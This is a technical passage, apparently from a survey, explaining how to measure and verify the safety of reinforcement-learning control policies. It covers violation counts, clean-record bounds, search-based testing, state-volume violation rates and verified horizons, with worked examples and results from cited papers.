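Papers also report violating steps, total safety cost and violations during training, and these can rank policies differently. Suppose two policies steer a robot across a room with a forbidden area, and the safety cost of each step is the robot's depth inside the area in centimetres. Each policy runs 10 times for 100 steps. Policy A enters the area in one execution and stays for 60 steps at a depth of 1 cm, which gives a total safety cost of 60. Policy B enters it in four executions, for 5 steps each time at a depth of 4 cm, which gives 20 violating steps and a total safety cost of 80. A therefore ranks higher on violating executions and total safety cost, while B ranks higher on violating steps. B also ranks higher on real-world violations during training, because it learned in a simulator, whereas A learned on the real robot and spent 5,000 steps in the area.

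| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions with a violation | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | A |
| Violating steps | 60 | 20 | B |
| Total safety cost | 60 | 80 | A |
| Real-world violating steps during training | 5,000 | 0 | B |

*SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, reports both the share of violating executions and the number of violating steps. It uses both because the share is the same whether violations are brief or long, while step counts are comparable only if executions have similar lengths.

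Step counts also depend on when an execution ends. If the robot had to stop at its first violation, A would have 1 violating step and B would have 4, which reverses their order. In the half-cheetah task used in *CAPSULE* (2026), the execution continues after the robot topples or breaks its speed limit, so every algorithm has a much higher violation count on that task.

A policy can also avoid violations by doing nothing. A robot arm that never picks up a glass can't drop it. *SafeManip* therefore also measures how many of a task's safety requirements apply during an execution, compared with a demonstration of the task.

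Many training methods limit the average safety cost instead of the violation frequency. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 25 per execution. A policy with zero cost in 90 executions and a cost of 100 in the other 10 has an average cost of 10. It meets the budget even though one execution in ten exceeds 25 by a factor of four.

A safety guarantee that holds with high probability does not necessarily limit the cost of every execution. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds with high probability over the randomness of learning, but it bounds an average cost, so a single execution may still exceed the limit.

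An average can limit the violation frequency if the cost is chosen carefully. Let U be the number of unsafe states in an execution. Every violating execution has U of at least 1, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the average of U. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to keep the violation probability below a chosen δ. In an execution with T + 1 states, each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state costs −δ/(T + 1). The total is U − δ, so an average total of zero or less means that the average of U is at most δ. (Discounting later costs adds a small error.)

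The converse does not hold. A policy that violates the specification in 1% of executions, for 50 steps each time, meets a 1% limit on violation frequency. But its average U is 0.5, which is 50 times the cost test's limit of δ = 0.01.

### Violations during training

Training violations matter when a policy learns on real equipment. In a driving task from *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), an agent trained in the real environment spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before reaching its best return. Agents trained inside a learned simulator spent none, because they never acted in the real environment while learning. This count does not measure how they drive after training.

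Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They proposed reporting the final policy's average cost per execution separately from the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps.

Their results over 18 tasks show that the final cost violation and the cost rate can disagree. Both measures are scaled so that PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, scores 1. A safety-constrained version of PPO had a final violation of 0.026 and a cost rate of 0.245, while a constrained version of TRPO, a related algorithm, scored 0.018 and 0.265. The TRPO version ended closer to the cost limit, but the PPO version was safer during training. These differences are small and come from three training runs per task, so they may be noise.

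Ray and colleagues acknowledge that cost rate can hide early violations in a long run, and that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. *CRAX* (2026) instead measures how far the cost exceeds its budget, averaged over training. On its task with a speed limit for a humanoid robot, every method met the budget at the end of training, but all but one had exceeded it earlier.

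A verifier checks a policy after training, so the rest of this section concerns the violation frequency of a finished policy.

### A clean record

A clean record still puts an upper bound on the violation frequency. If the true frequency is p and the executions are independent, the chance that all N are clean is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N.

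If the true frequency were above this bound, the chance of seeing no violations would be less than 5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

If 1,000 executions contain no violations, the upper bound on the violation frequency is therefore 0.3%. With 100 executions, the default in the multi-agent study above, the bound is 3%. For VIPER's 50 perfect games of toy Pong, it is 6%, so those games were consistent with the solver's finding of a starting state from which the policy loses.

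The upper bound on the violation probability rises with the confidence level and the number of violations observed. After N executions with no violations, the bound is about 4.6/N at 99% confidence and 6.9/N at 99.9%. At 95% confidence, it is about 4.7/N after one violation and 6.3/N after two.

Rare failures need very large samples. König and colleagues found a cart-pole tree with a near-maximal return that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. If that is the true frequency, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 executions is

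1 − (1 − 0.00000012)^1,000 ≈ 0.012%.

With a failure probability of 0.00000012, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 25 million executions (3 / 0.00000012). These failures occur within 200 steps, which last 4 seconds at 50 decisions a second, so the test would take a single physical cart more than three years. Even the estimate from 100 million samples is rough, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 21 failures per 100 million.

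The bound applies to one fixed policy, and pooling results from several policies can obscure this. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* evaluates each training method on 10,000 executions, 1,000 from each of ten separately trained policies. If none of the 10,000 had a violation, the average violation frequency across the ten policies would be at most 0.03% with 95% confidence. The corresponding bound for any single policy would be 0.3%, because it would be based on only 1,000 executions.

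### Where executions start

The violation frequency also depends on how often executions begin in difficult states. Suppose two cart-pole policies have these chances of failure:

| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting near the centre | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Starting near the edge | 20% | 5% |
| Overall, if 1% of executions start near the edge | 0.30% | 0.55% |
| Overall, if 10% start near the edge | 2.09% | 0.95% |

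Policy C is safer in the first setting and policy D is safer in the second, although neither policy has changed. A 3/N bound applies to deployment only if the test draws its starting states and any other random conditions from the same distribution as in deployment.

### Searching for failures

Search-based testing gives up on representative sampling and looks for executions that are likely to fail. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a tester called STARLA around a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates:

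1. Run the policy from random starting states to get a first population of executions.
2. Score each execution. Promising ones have a low reward, a high predicted probability of failure, or many decisions where the policy barely preferred its chosen action to the next best.
3. Create new candidates. Crossover joins the beginning of one execution to the end of another at states with similar Q-values. Mutation makes a small, realistic change to one state and runs the policy from there.
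4. Keep the best candidates and repeat, for up to ten generations.
5. Execute the candidates that look faulty and keep those that really fail.

The failure predictor is a random forest whose inputs are the groups of similar states that an execution visits. It correctly classified 97% of held-out executions in cart-pole and 99% in mountain car, where an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. In cart-pole, an execution counted as a failure only if the cart ran off the track, even if the pole fell. In mountain car, failure meant crossing the left-hand border.

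Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing on the same number of executions. For each task, the smaller execution budget excludes the first 1,500 random executions, and the larger one includes them. The percentages here are the number of failures divided by the execution budget.

| Task and budget | Failures, random testing | Failures, STARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 5,441 executions | 1,789 (33%) | 2,367 (44%) |
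| Cart-pole, 6,941 executions | 2,291 (33%) | 2,861 (41%) |
| Mountain car, 2,948 executions | 390 (13%) | 466 (16%) |
| Mountain car, 4,448 executions | 591 (13%) | 657 (15%) |

STARLA found between 11% and 32% more failures than random testing. But only the random-testing percentages estimate how often violations occur, and they stay the same when the budget changes. STARLA's percentages depend on how hard it searches and how many random executions are mixed in. Converting them to a frequency would require knowing how much more likely the search made each execution and weighting the results to compensate.

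These policies also failed easily. The cart-pole agent kept the pole up for only 124 of 200 steps on average, and Zolfagharian and colleagues expect far fewer failures in real systems. If a policy fails 12 times in 100 million executions, the first 1,500 random executions would almost certainly contain no failures, so the predictor would have to learn from failures recorded during training, when the policy behaved differently. Random testing may also outperform STARLA when simulation is fast, because a STARLA run took 89 minutes on cart-pole, enough time to simulate many ordinary executions.

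Search can have a much larger advantage when it uses a model of the environment, as in Bak and Tran's backward search for ACAS Xu collisions.

### Probably approximately safe guarantees

A sampled frequency can come with a formal guarantee. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, sample N executions, label each safe or unsafe, and fit a function that marks out a region of states where the policy appears safe. Their guarantee uses an existing theorem about optimisation from random samples. Let m be the number of adjustable parameters in the function and k the number of sampled violations that the fit may leave out. The condition is

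C(k + m − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to k + m − 1,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the condition holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N executions, a new execution violates the constraints with probability at most ε.

"Approximately" refers to ε, the violation frequency that the guarantee allows, and "probably" refers to δ, the chance that the sample was misleading. With ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.001, the guarantee means 99.9% confidence that at most 15% of executions violate the constraints, rather than that 99.9% of executions are safe.

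With no violations and one parameter, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which is the 3/N rule when δ = 0.05. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, it gives ε ≈ 0.7%. With ten parameters, ε rises to a little over 2%, because a more flexible function can overfit the sample.

Prashant and Easwaran fit two such regions, one strict and one generous, to get lower and upper bounds on the violation frequency. A neural network first compresses each state, which is an image, into a few numbers. They then train the policy further on situations between the two regions, where its safety is uncertain, and recalculate the bounds from new executions.

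With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the bounds on the violation rate for cart-pole narrowed from 21–48% to 10–15%, compared with 21–43% after ordinary further training. The 15% upper bound still allows a violation in about one in seven executions. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the bounds narrowed from 11–41% to 9–18%, compared with 20–45% after ordinary further training.

The reported bounds may also be too optimistic, because Prashant and Easwaran calculate them with a simplified formula. With one parameter and no violations in the sample, that formula gives ε = 0 for any number of executions, whereas the theorem gives 0.7% for 1,000. The guarantee also assumes that deployment produces the same distribution of executions as sampling, and that every starting state is safe.

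### Can a count establish safety?

No finite number of executions without a violation proves that a policy never fails. König and colleagues argue that no probabilistic guarantee is sufficient where safety is critical, and that policies used there need a formal proof. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, accepts that no testing method can guarantee finding every violation, and adds a monitor that checks the policy while it runs.

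The objection is right when a failure must never happen, but many decisions depend on how often failures happen, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't measure. A verifier that finds a counterexample returns "violated" both for the tree that fails 12 times in 100 million and for the STARLA agent that runs off the track in a third of its executions. At 100,000 executions a day, the first policy would fail about once every 83 days and the second about 33,000 times a day.

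According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, medical regulators call for the 3/N rule to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant has had. The same calculation shows that 1,000 clean executions are too few for the fleet, because they rule out only failure frequencies above 0.3%, which would still allow 300 failures a day.

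However, an upper bound is a poor estimate of the failure frequency. Suppose one policy has no failures in 100 executions and another has 200 failures in 10,000. Their 95% upper bounds are about 3% and 2.2%, so choosing the lower bound selects the policy that is known to fail, mostly because it was tested more. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can lead to bad decisions. It recommends combining the data with prior knowledge, such as the failure frequencies of similar policies, and using the whole range of plausible frequencies instead of only the upper bound.

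## Violation rate over a set of states

A violation frequency depends on where executions start and which states they pass through. The violation rate depends on neither. It takes a fixed set of states X and measures how much of that set the policy gets wrong:

violation rate = volume of the states in X where the policy picks a forbidden action / volume of X.

The safe rate is 1 minus the violation rate. In two dimensions, "volume" means area, and on a finite grid it means the number of points.

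Suppose the cart in cart-pole is at rest in the centre. X contains pole angles θ from 0.1 to 0.2 radians to the right and angular velocities ω from 0 to 1 radian per second, so the pole leans right and is not swinging back. The property forbids "left" everywhere in X. The policy's score for "right" exceeds its score for "left" by θ + 0.1ω − 0.12. The policy pushes left where this margin is negative, which is a triangle in X with perpendicular sides of 0.02 and 0.2. The triangle's area is 0.002 and the area of X is 0.1, so the violation rate is 2%.

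### Cutting the set into boxes

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) introduced the two rates in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*. Their method computes the range of each action's score over a box of states and compares the ranges:

- If the forbidden action's highest score is below another action's lowest score, the policy never picks it in this box, and the box is safe.
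- If the forbidden action's lowest score is above the highest scores of all the others, the policy violates the property everywhere in the box.
- If neither holds, the method cuts the box into smaller ones and tries again.

Splitting the set of states into smaller boxes may be necessary even when the score ranges are exact. If one score is x and the other is x + 0.1, for x between 0 and 1, the second is always higher, but the ranges [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.1] overlap. The ranges no longer overlap within boxes narrower than 0.1.

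In the cart-pole example, a verifier can work directly with the margin between the two scores. A cut at θ = 0.15 lets it prove the upper half of X safe, because the margin there is always positive. A cut at ω = 0.5 does the same for half of the rest. After four such cuts, the verifier has proved 93.75% of X safe, so the violation rate is between 0 and 6.25%. Further cuts narrow this interval, but boxes never fit the triangle's sloping side exactly, so the method needs a minimum box size at which to stop. If any boxes are still undecided then, the two computed rates add up to less than 100%.

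The 2020 method found its score ranges by running the network on random states from each box. Sampled ranges can be too narrow, so the method may label a box safe even though it contains a violation, which is why it is called "semi-formal". On three ACAS properties, its safe rates were within one percentage point of those from the formal verifier Neurify, and it ran 400% to 726% faster.

*Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) then introduced ProVe, which replaces the samples with interval bounds that contain every score the network can produce in the box, so each label is proven. ProVe processes many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. For a robot that navigates by laser, the smallest box size was the sensor's precision.

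### Equal reward, different violation rates

Corsi and colleagues used ProVe to compare six collision-avoidance networks that all earned the maximum reward. They checked two properties, that a network never turns left when an intruder is close on the left and never turns right when one is close on the right. They estimated collisions by comparing each network's choices with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous encounters.

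| Violation rate | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| About 50% | 14.21% |
| About 40% | 9.34% |
| About 30% | 8.22% |
| About 20% | 5.04% |
| About 10% | 3.71% |
| About 5% | 0.72% |

Reward did not distinguish these networks, but ranking them by violation rate gave the same order as ranking them by collision estimate. A seventh network satisfied all 15 original ACAS properties and still had a collision estimate of 0.56%, so the two simple properties were nearly as informative as the original 15.

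The neat ordering is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked the six networks to spread out the violation rates, and each row is a single network. The collision estimate is also similar in kind to the violation rate, because it counts wrong actions instead of simulated crashes.

In both papers, safety and success did not always change together during training. In the 2020 experiments, a robot learning to navigate without a map had a high safe rate at first because it hardly moved. Later the safe rate rose and fell with the success rate. Around epoch 25,000, the safe rate dropped while the success rate stayed high, because the robot was learning shorter paths that ran closer to obstacles. Anyone choosing among saved copies of a policy with equal success rates could therefore pick the one with the lowest violation rate.

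### Counting violating states

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, compute the violation rate exactly by calling a complete verifier twice on each box of states. The first call looks for a violating state and the second for a safe one. The box's violation rate is 0% if the first call finds nothing and 100% if the second finds nothing. If both find one, the method halves the box and repeats the calls on each half. In their example, a network with two inputs violates its property at 8,951 of the 10,201 points on a grid, or 87.7%.

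The same paper proves that this counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems: how many assignments satisfy a list of clauses, for example, instead of whether any does. The proof translates 3SAT into a network so that each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast way to count violating inputs would therefore also count satisfying assignments, which researchers believe to be harder than finding one. (The proof counts points on a grid, since isolated points have no volume.)

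The exact method took over three hours for small networks with two inputs. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

CountingProVe, the paper's approximate method, gives a lower bound on the rate as follows:

1. Sample some violating states and cut the box so that about half of them fall on each side.
2. Keep one side at random and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count.
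4. After s cuts, multiply the count by 2^s and divide by a safety factor 2^β.
5. Run the whole procedure t times and keep the lowest result.

Suppose 800 of 10,000 states violate the property, and three cuts leave a box containing 90 of those violating states. The estimate is then 90 × 2³ = 720 violating states, or 7.2%, before the safety factor.

Each violating state remains after s random choices with probability 1/2^s, so multiplying the remaining count by 2^s gives the right count on average, even if the cuts divide the states unevenly. Dividing this estimate by 2^β lowers its average to 1/2^β of the true count. By Markov's inequality, a single run overshoots the true value with probability at most 1/2^β, and all t runs overshoot with probability at most 1/2^(βt). Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, which limits that last probability to 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%. Applying the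 same method to safe states gives an upper bound.

For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took 246 minutes to place the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. In a later paper, described below, sampling a million random states for the same network and property gave an estimate of 0.75% in 0.6 seconds. The standard formula for a sampled proportion gives a 99% confidence interval of about 0.73% to 0.77%. Random sampling is therefore much better for estimating the rate, but it doesn't map the violating regions and can't prove that the rate is zero.

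### Mapping the violating region

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, look for the safe regions themselves. Their tool, ε-ProVe, splits boxes as ProVe does but classifies each one using random samples. It labels a box safe if all n samples in it are safe, and unsafe if all n violate the property. Otherwise, it splits the box again.

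About 1,380 clean samples give 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a box is safe, by the same calculation as the 3/N rule for clean records. For 99.9% confidence that this holds for every box in a set of 10,000, each box needs about 3,200 clean samples, and ε-ProVe uses 3,500. Up to 0.5% of a box labelled safe may still violate the property.

The set of states for which a network gives a certain output is called a preimage. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, score methods that approximate a preimage by a collection of boxes on two measures:

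coverage = volume of the preimage inside the boxes / volume of the whole preimage,

error = volume inside the boxes but outside the preimage / volume of the boxes.

Suppose the preimage has volume 200. The boxes have volume 190, of which 180 lies inside the preimage. Coverage is 180 / 200 = 90%, and error is 10 / 190 = 5.3%. Low coverage means the boxes leave out much of the preimage, and high error means they include many states outside it.

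RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random states with the network's output and fits many shallow decision trees to them. Each leaf of a tree is a box. RF-ProVe takes the leaves that contain only target states, draws fresh samples inside them and discards any leaf where a sample fails. Without this second check, the error in a lunar-landing task rose from 0.3% to 3.54%. RF-ProVe uses the sample size for a single box, so its 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately.

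The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues reprints the comparison, but the box counts here come from the original paper. VCAS is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Dubin's rejoin is a task in which one aircraft has to join another in formation.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s | 131 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s | 15 |
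| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s | 122 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s | 15 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s | 1,002 |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s | 4,929 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s | 136 |

PREMAP has zero error because it includes a box only after proving that all of it belongs to the preimage. Its coverage is an estimate from 10,000 random states. The coverage target for both tasks was 90%, so the small differences in coverage on VCAS don't show which method is better. On Dubin's rejoin, only RF-ProVe reached the target, and ε-ProVe ran into memory limits. On the lunar-landing task, RF-ProVe was slower than ε-ProVe, taking 59 seconds compared with 12.2, but it needed 42 boxes instead of 440.

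The survey describes these figures as coverage of the "unsafe preimage", but in the original experiments the preimage is the set of states where the network selects a certain action, whether or not that action is a mistake. The table therefore compares how well the methods map this set, and its percentages are not violation rates.

### The violation rate as a training signal

Safe training methods often penalise a robot only when it collides, so the robot has to collide many times to learn where the danger is. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) instead penalise a policy for choosing unsafe actions in states around the robot's current one. Each property forbids an action in a box of states, such as going forward when an obstacle is close in front. When the robot enters a box, the method samples states from it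 and runs the network on them. The share of samples in which the network picks the forbidden action approximates the violation rate, and the method subtracts this share from the reward. If the robot collides in a state that no property covers, the method adds a property that forbids the same action in a small box around that state.

Full verification would be far too slow to repeat during training. Averaged over three properties, the verifier ProVe took about 2 minutes 37 seconds to compute a violation rate of 76.53%, while an estimate from 100 samples took 0.05 seconds and gave 76.00%.

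Marchesini and colleagues tested the trained policies in an unfamiliar room where the robot could pass through obstacles at a cost.

| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety term | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| PPO with a collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| PPO with a violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| PPO with a limit on collision cost | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The violation penalty gave the lowest collision cost and the most goals of the three safety methods. The collision cost is better evidence of safety than a low violation rate would be, because the policy was trained directly to reduce the violation rate. When the researchers checked the policies with ProVe, the average violation rate with moving obstacles was about 10% under the violation penalty and 15% under the collision penalty. With fixed obstacles, the rates were 37% and 40%, a difference well within the variation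 between training runs.

### The adversarial rate

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change that causes a network to make a mistake. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses the adversarial rate to measure a policy's exposure to such inputs. Like the violation rate, the adversarial rate is the share of the input volume that violates a property, but the paper interprets the violating states as disturbed versions of normal observations.

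Their first task is a grid world in which the agent sees its position with random noise of up to half a cell and must not step towards a neighbouring obstacle. They tested 25 policies for about 120,000 actions each and saw no collisions, but ProVe still found adversarial rates of 0.05% to 0.09%. Tests that drew states uniformly from the volume ProVe analysed would have found roughly 60 to 108 violations per policy. When the researchers sampled near the violating inputs instead, 1.1% to 2.1% of trials ended in collisions.

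In a robot navigation task, the collision rate rose from 1–2% in ordinary tests to 17–23% near the violating inputs. The adversarial rate did not predict the size of the increase. The policy with an adversarial rate of 1.4% collided in 23% of the trials near violating inputs, while the one with a rate of 2.8% collided in 21%.

The violating inputs were also specific to each policy. In states that were dangerous for one navigation policy, the collision rates of the others stayed at 1–3%, and in the grid world the unsafe regions moved as training continued. A map of violating states must therefore be remade after any retraining. Larger networks tended to have higher adversarial rates. In navigation, the average rose from 1.69% with two layers of 32 nodes to 4.59% with six layers of 256.

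### Volume and visits

A robot crosses a building with 1,000 square metres of floor. Policy E takes a forbidden action everywhere in a storeroom of 10 square metres, which it enters once in a million executions. Policy F takes a forbidden action only in a doorway of 0.1 square metres, which every execution must cross.

| | Policy E | Policy F |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Violation frequency | 0.0001% | 100% |

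By volume, F looks a hundred times safer, yet it breaks the specification in every execution.

The ProVe paper by Corsi and colleagues calls the violation rate an upper bound on the actual probability of failure, but policy F is a counterexample. The paper supports the claim with a plot of 10,000 cart-pole episodes, in which the policy rarely visited the violating states. The rate is therefore too pessimistic for that policy, but the plot doesn't show whether the same holds for a policy whose mistakes lie on its usual path. The 2020 paper more carefully states that the rate could be an upper or a lower bound, because some states are more likely than others. Even if F made each decision in a fresh random state, its 0.01% violation rate would give it about a 2% chance of a violation over 200 decisions.

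The choice of X also affects the rate. If the cart-pole set ran from 0.1 to 0.3 radians instead of 0.1 to 0.2, the violation rate of the same policy would halve to 1%, though most of the added states lie beyond the angle at which the execution has already failed. In the robot task with the violation penalty, the property for an obstacle in front lets the ten other laser readings take any values independently. Many of these combinations could not occur in a real room, but they all count towards the volume.

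One remedy is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it. The weighted rate is the share of visits to states in X in which the policy picks a forbidden action. If executions last 200 steps, with one step in the doorway, F's weighted rate is 1/200, or 0.5%. If E spends 20 steps in the storeroom on each rare visit, its weighted rate is 20 / (200 × 1,000,000), or 0.00001%. The weighted rates put E and F in the right order, but F's 0.5% is a share of steps, so it doesn't show that every execution fails.

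Weighting loses much of what verification provides. The exact visiting frequencies are usually unknown, so they have to be estimated by running the policy. A test of 1,000 executions has a 99.9% chance of never entering E's storeroom, in which case the weighted rate would be estimated as zero. The 200,000 states in such a test are not independent samples, because neighbouring steps in an execution are similar. The estimate also applies only to the conditions of the test. If a blocked corridor sent the robot through the storeroom, E would start to fail, a problem that its 1% violation rate would have revealed but its weighted rate would not.

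The two approaches can be combined. The survey by Marzari and colleagues suggests judging the remaining risk by the size or the probability of the unsafe regions. A verifier can map these regions, and executions can then show how often the policy enters them. But the map's coverage is also measured by volume. If one policy made both mistakes, the doorway would make up just under 1% of the violating volume, so a map with 99% coverage could leave it out.

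The violation rate limits the violation frequency in one case. If X contains every state the policy can reach and a verifier proves that no state in X violates the property, then no execution can violate it. Finding such a set requires both the policy and a model of the environment.

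## Horizon, starting states and environment model covered by a proof

The word "verified" doesn't show how much a verifier proved. One closed-loop proof may cover 10 steps from a small box of starting states, while another covers every future step from a much larger set. Three measures describe this size:

- **Verified steps** are the steps for which the verifier proves that no execution from the starting set S₀ becomes unsafe. If the computed reachable sets first touch the unsafe region at step 28, the policy has 27 verified steps.
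- **The share of starting states proved safe** is the volume of the part of S₀ for which the verifier proves the property over a fixed horizon, divided by the volume of S₀.
- **The certified region** is a set of states for which the proof has no time limit. It may be an invariant set, which no execution leaves once inside, or part of a region of attraction, from which every execution settles at its target.

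Suppose a verifier splits S₀ into four equal parts and proves them safe for 200, 200, 120 and 30 steps. The policy then has 30 verified steps, the lowest of the four. The verifier has proved 100% of starting states safe for 30 steps, 75% for 120 and 50% for 200. Retraining that raises the weakest part from 30 steps to 120 would quadruple the policy's verified steps but leave the share proved safe for 200 steps at 50%.

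The time a proof covers also depends on the length of each step. A 200-step proof covers 4 seconds of cart-pole, but over three minutes for a controller that acts once a second.

### Verified steps for cart-pole trees

VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, verifies decision trees and retrains those that fail. For cart-pole, its verifier stores the reachable states as boxes and repeats four operations at every step:

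1. Cut each box along the tree's tests, so that the tree chooses a single action throughout each piece.
2. Compute a box that contains every state to which the piece can move under that action.
3. Discard duplicates and any box that lies inside another box with the same action.
4. Check whether a remaining box overlaps the unsafe region.

König and colleagues trained 21 trees with VIPER and 32 policies with SYMPOL, then picked three from each group with an average return of at least 490 out of 500. All six passed a 10-step check, the horizon of VIPER's original cart-pole proof. None had a proof for 200 steps, and one was verified for only 27 steps, about half a second.

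An overlap can be a false alarm, so the researchers also simulated executions from 100 million random starting states. They found real failures before step 200 for two of the six policies, including the tree that fails from only 12 of those states. They found real failures for 20 of the 21 VIPER trees.

VESPA uses the failed proofs to choose where some of the new training executions start. It traces each violating box back ten steps, then starts half of the executions from the resulting regions and half from S₀. After retraining, it verifies the tree and keeps it if it has at least as many verified steps as before. A control version runs the same loop but starts all training executions from S₀. Each version had 48 runs of up to 11 rounds.

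| | Before | VESPA | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean verified steps | 63.8 | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
| Mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Runs that ran out of memory | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

Some step counts are given as "at least" a number because the verifier can run out of memory. The tree keeps splitting boxes, so their number grows. If memory runs out at step 111 before any overlap appears, the verifier has proved 110 steps and the result for step 111 is unknown, so the tree is counted as having at least 110 verified steps. A mean that includes such values is also a lower bound. For example, trees with 60, at least 90 and at least 120 steps average at least 90.

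Lower bounds also make comparisons harder. A tree with at least 110 verified steps beats one with exactly 95, but it cannot be ranked against one with at least 120. After three rounds, VESPA's tree had more verified steps than the control's in 26 of 48 pairs and fewer in 5. By the end, it had more in 14 pairs and fewer in 2. The other 32 pairs were equal or could not be ranked, as more runs had reached the memory limit.

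The starting mean of 63.8 may not be typical of such trees either, because König and colleagues excluded 13 training seeds for which memory ran out before the first overlap appeared. Some of the excluded trees may have had longer verified horizons.

The number of verified steps also depends on how finely the verifier divides the starting set. König and colleagues took the part of S₀ that led to the first overlap and split it into 16 boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every box passed the step at which the original proof had failed, with the same tree. Numbers of verified steps are therefore comparable between policies only under the same verifier settings.

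The return probably dropped because the new training executions ended at step 200, the horizon of the intended proof, while the return counts up to 500 steps. A tree can drop the pole after step 200 without affecting its retraining or its proof.

### Share of starting states in mountain car

A 200-step proof of an "always" requirement, such as cart-pole's, does not show that the requirement holds after step 200. For an "eventually" requirement such as mountain car's, a proof over a fixed number of steps can be enough, because the requirement is met once the car reaches its goal. In a version of mountain car with continuous actions, König and colleagues required the car to reach the goal within 200 steps when starting at rest from any position between −0.6 and −0.4. They divided this range into 16,384 equal parts and verified each one separately.

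Before retraining, an average of 55.7% of the parts passed. After up to five rounds of VESPA, 99.6% passed, and 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for the whole range, compared with 46 of 60 for the control. Earlier proofs for this task covered only 15–30% of the starting positions. The mean return rose from 84 to 92. The reward favours reaching the goal quickly, so a faster policy does better on both measures.

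The share is also close to exact here. In a separate check with a coarser division, simulation found a real failure in 2,698 of the 2,737 parts that had no proof, so at most 39 could be false alarms.

### Verified horizons for neural networks

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) reports two measures for neural-network controllers. "Verified-K" is the share of starting regions proved safe for K steps, and "Verified-Max" is the largest number of steps for which every starting region is proved safe.

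Their training method extends the horizon one step at a time. At each step, it verifies the controller and trains it further on the regions that fail and on those that came close to failing at earlier steps. If one network cannot cover the whole starting set, the method trains several and picks one according to the starting state. The researchers compared it with five safe-training methods that do not aim for a proof.

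| Task | Verified steps, Wu and colleagues | Verified steps, best other method | Reward, Wu and colleagues | Highest reward, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

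Training for a proof greatly reduced reward only on lane following. On the other tasks, it reduced reward little or not at all compared with the best other method.

The two measures can give very different results. In lane following, a method called RESPO had proofs for 99.8% of the starting regions at 80 steps but a verified horizon of only 7, because the remaining regions failed early. For the 3D drone, one method had proofs for 41.1% of the regions at 15 steps but a verified horizon of 1. A version of PPO with a cost penalty had proofs for none of the regions at 15 steps but a verified horizon of 3.

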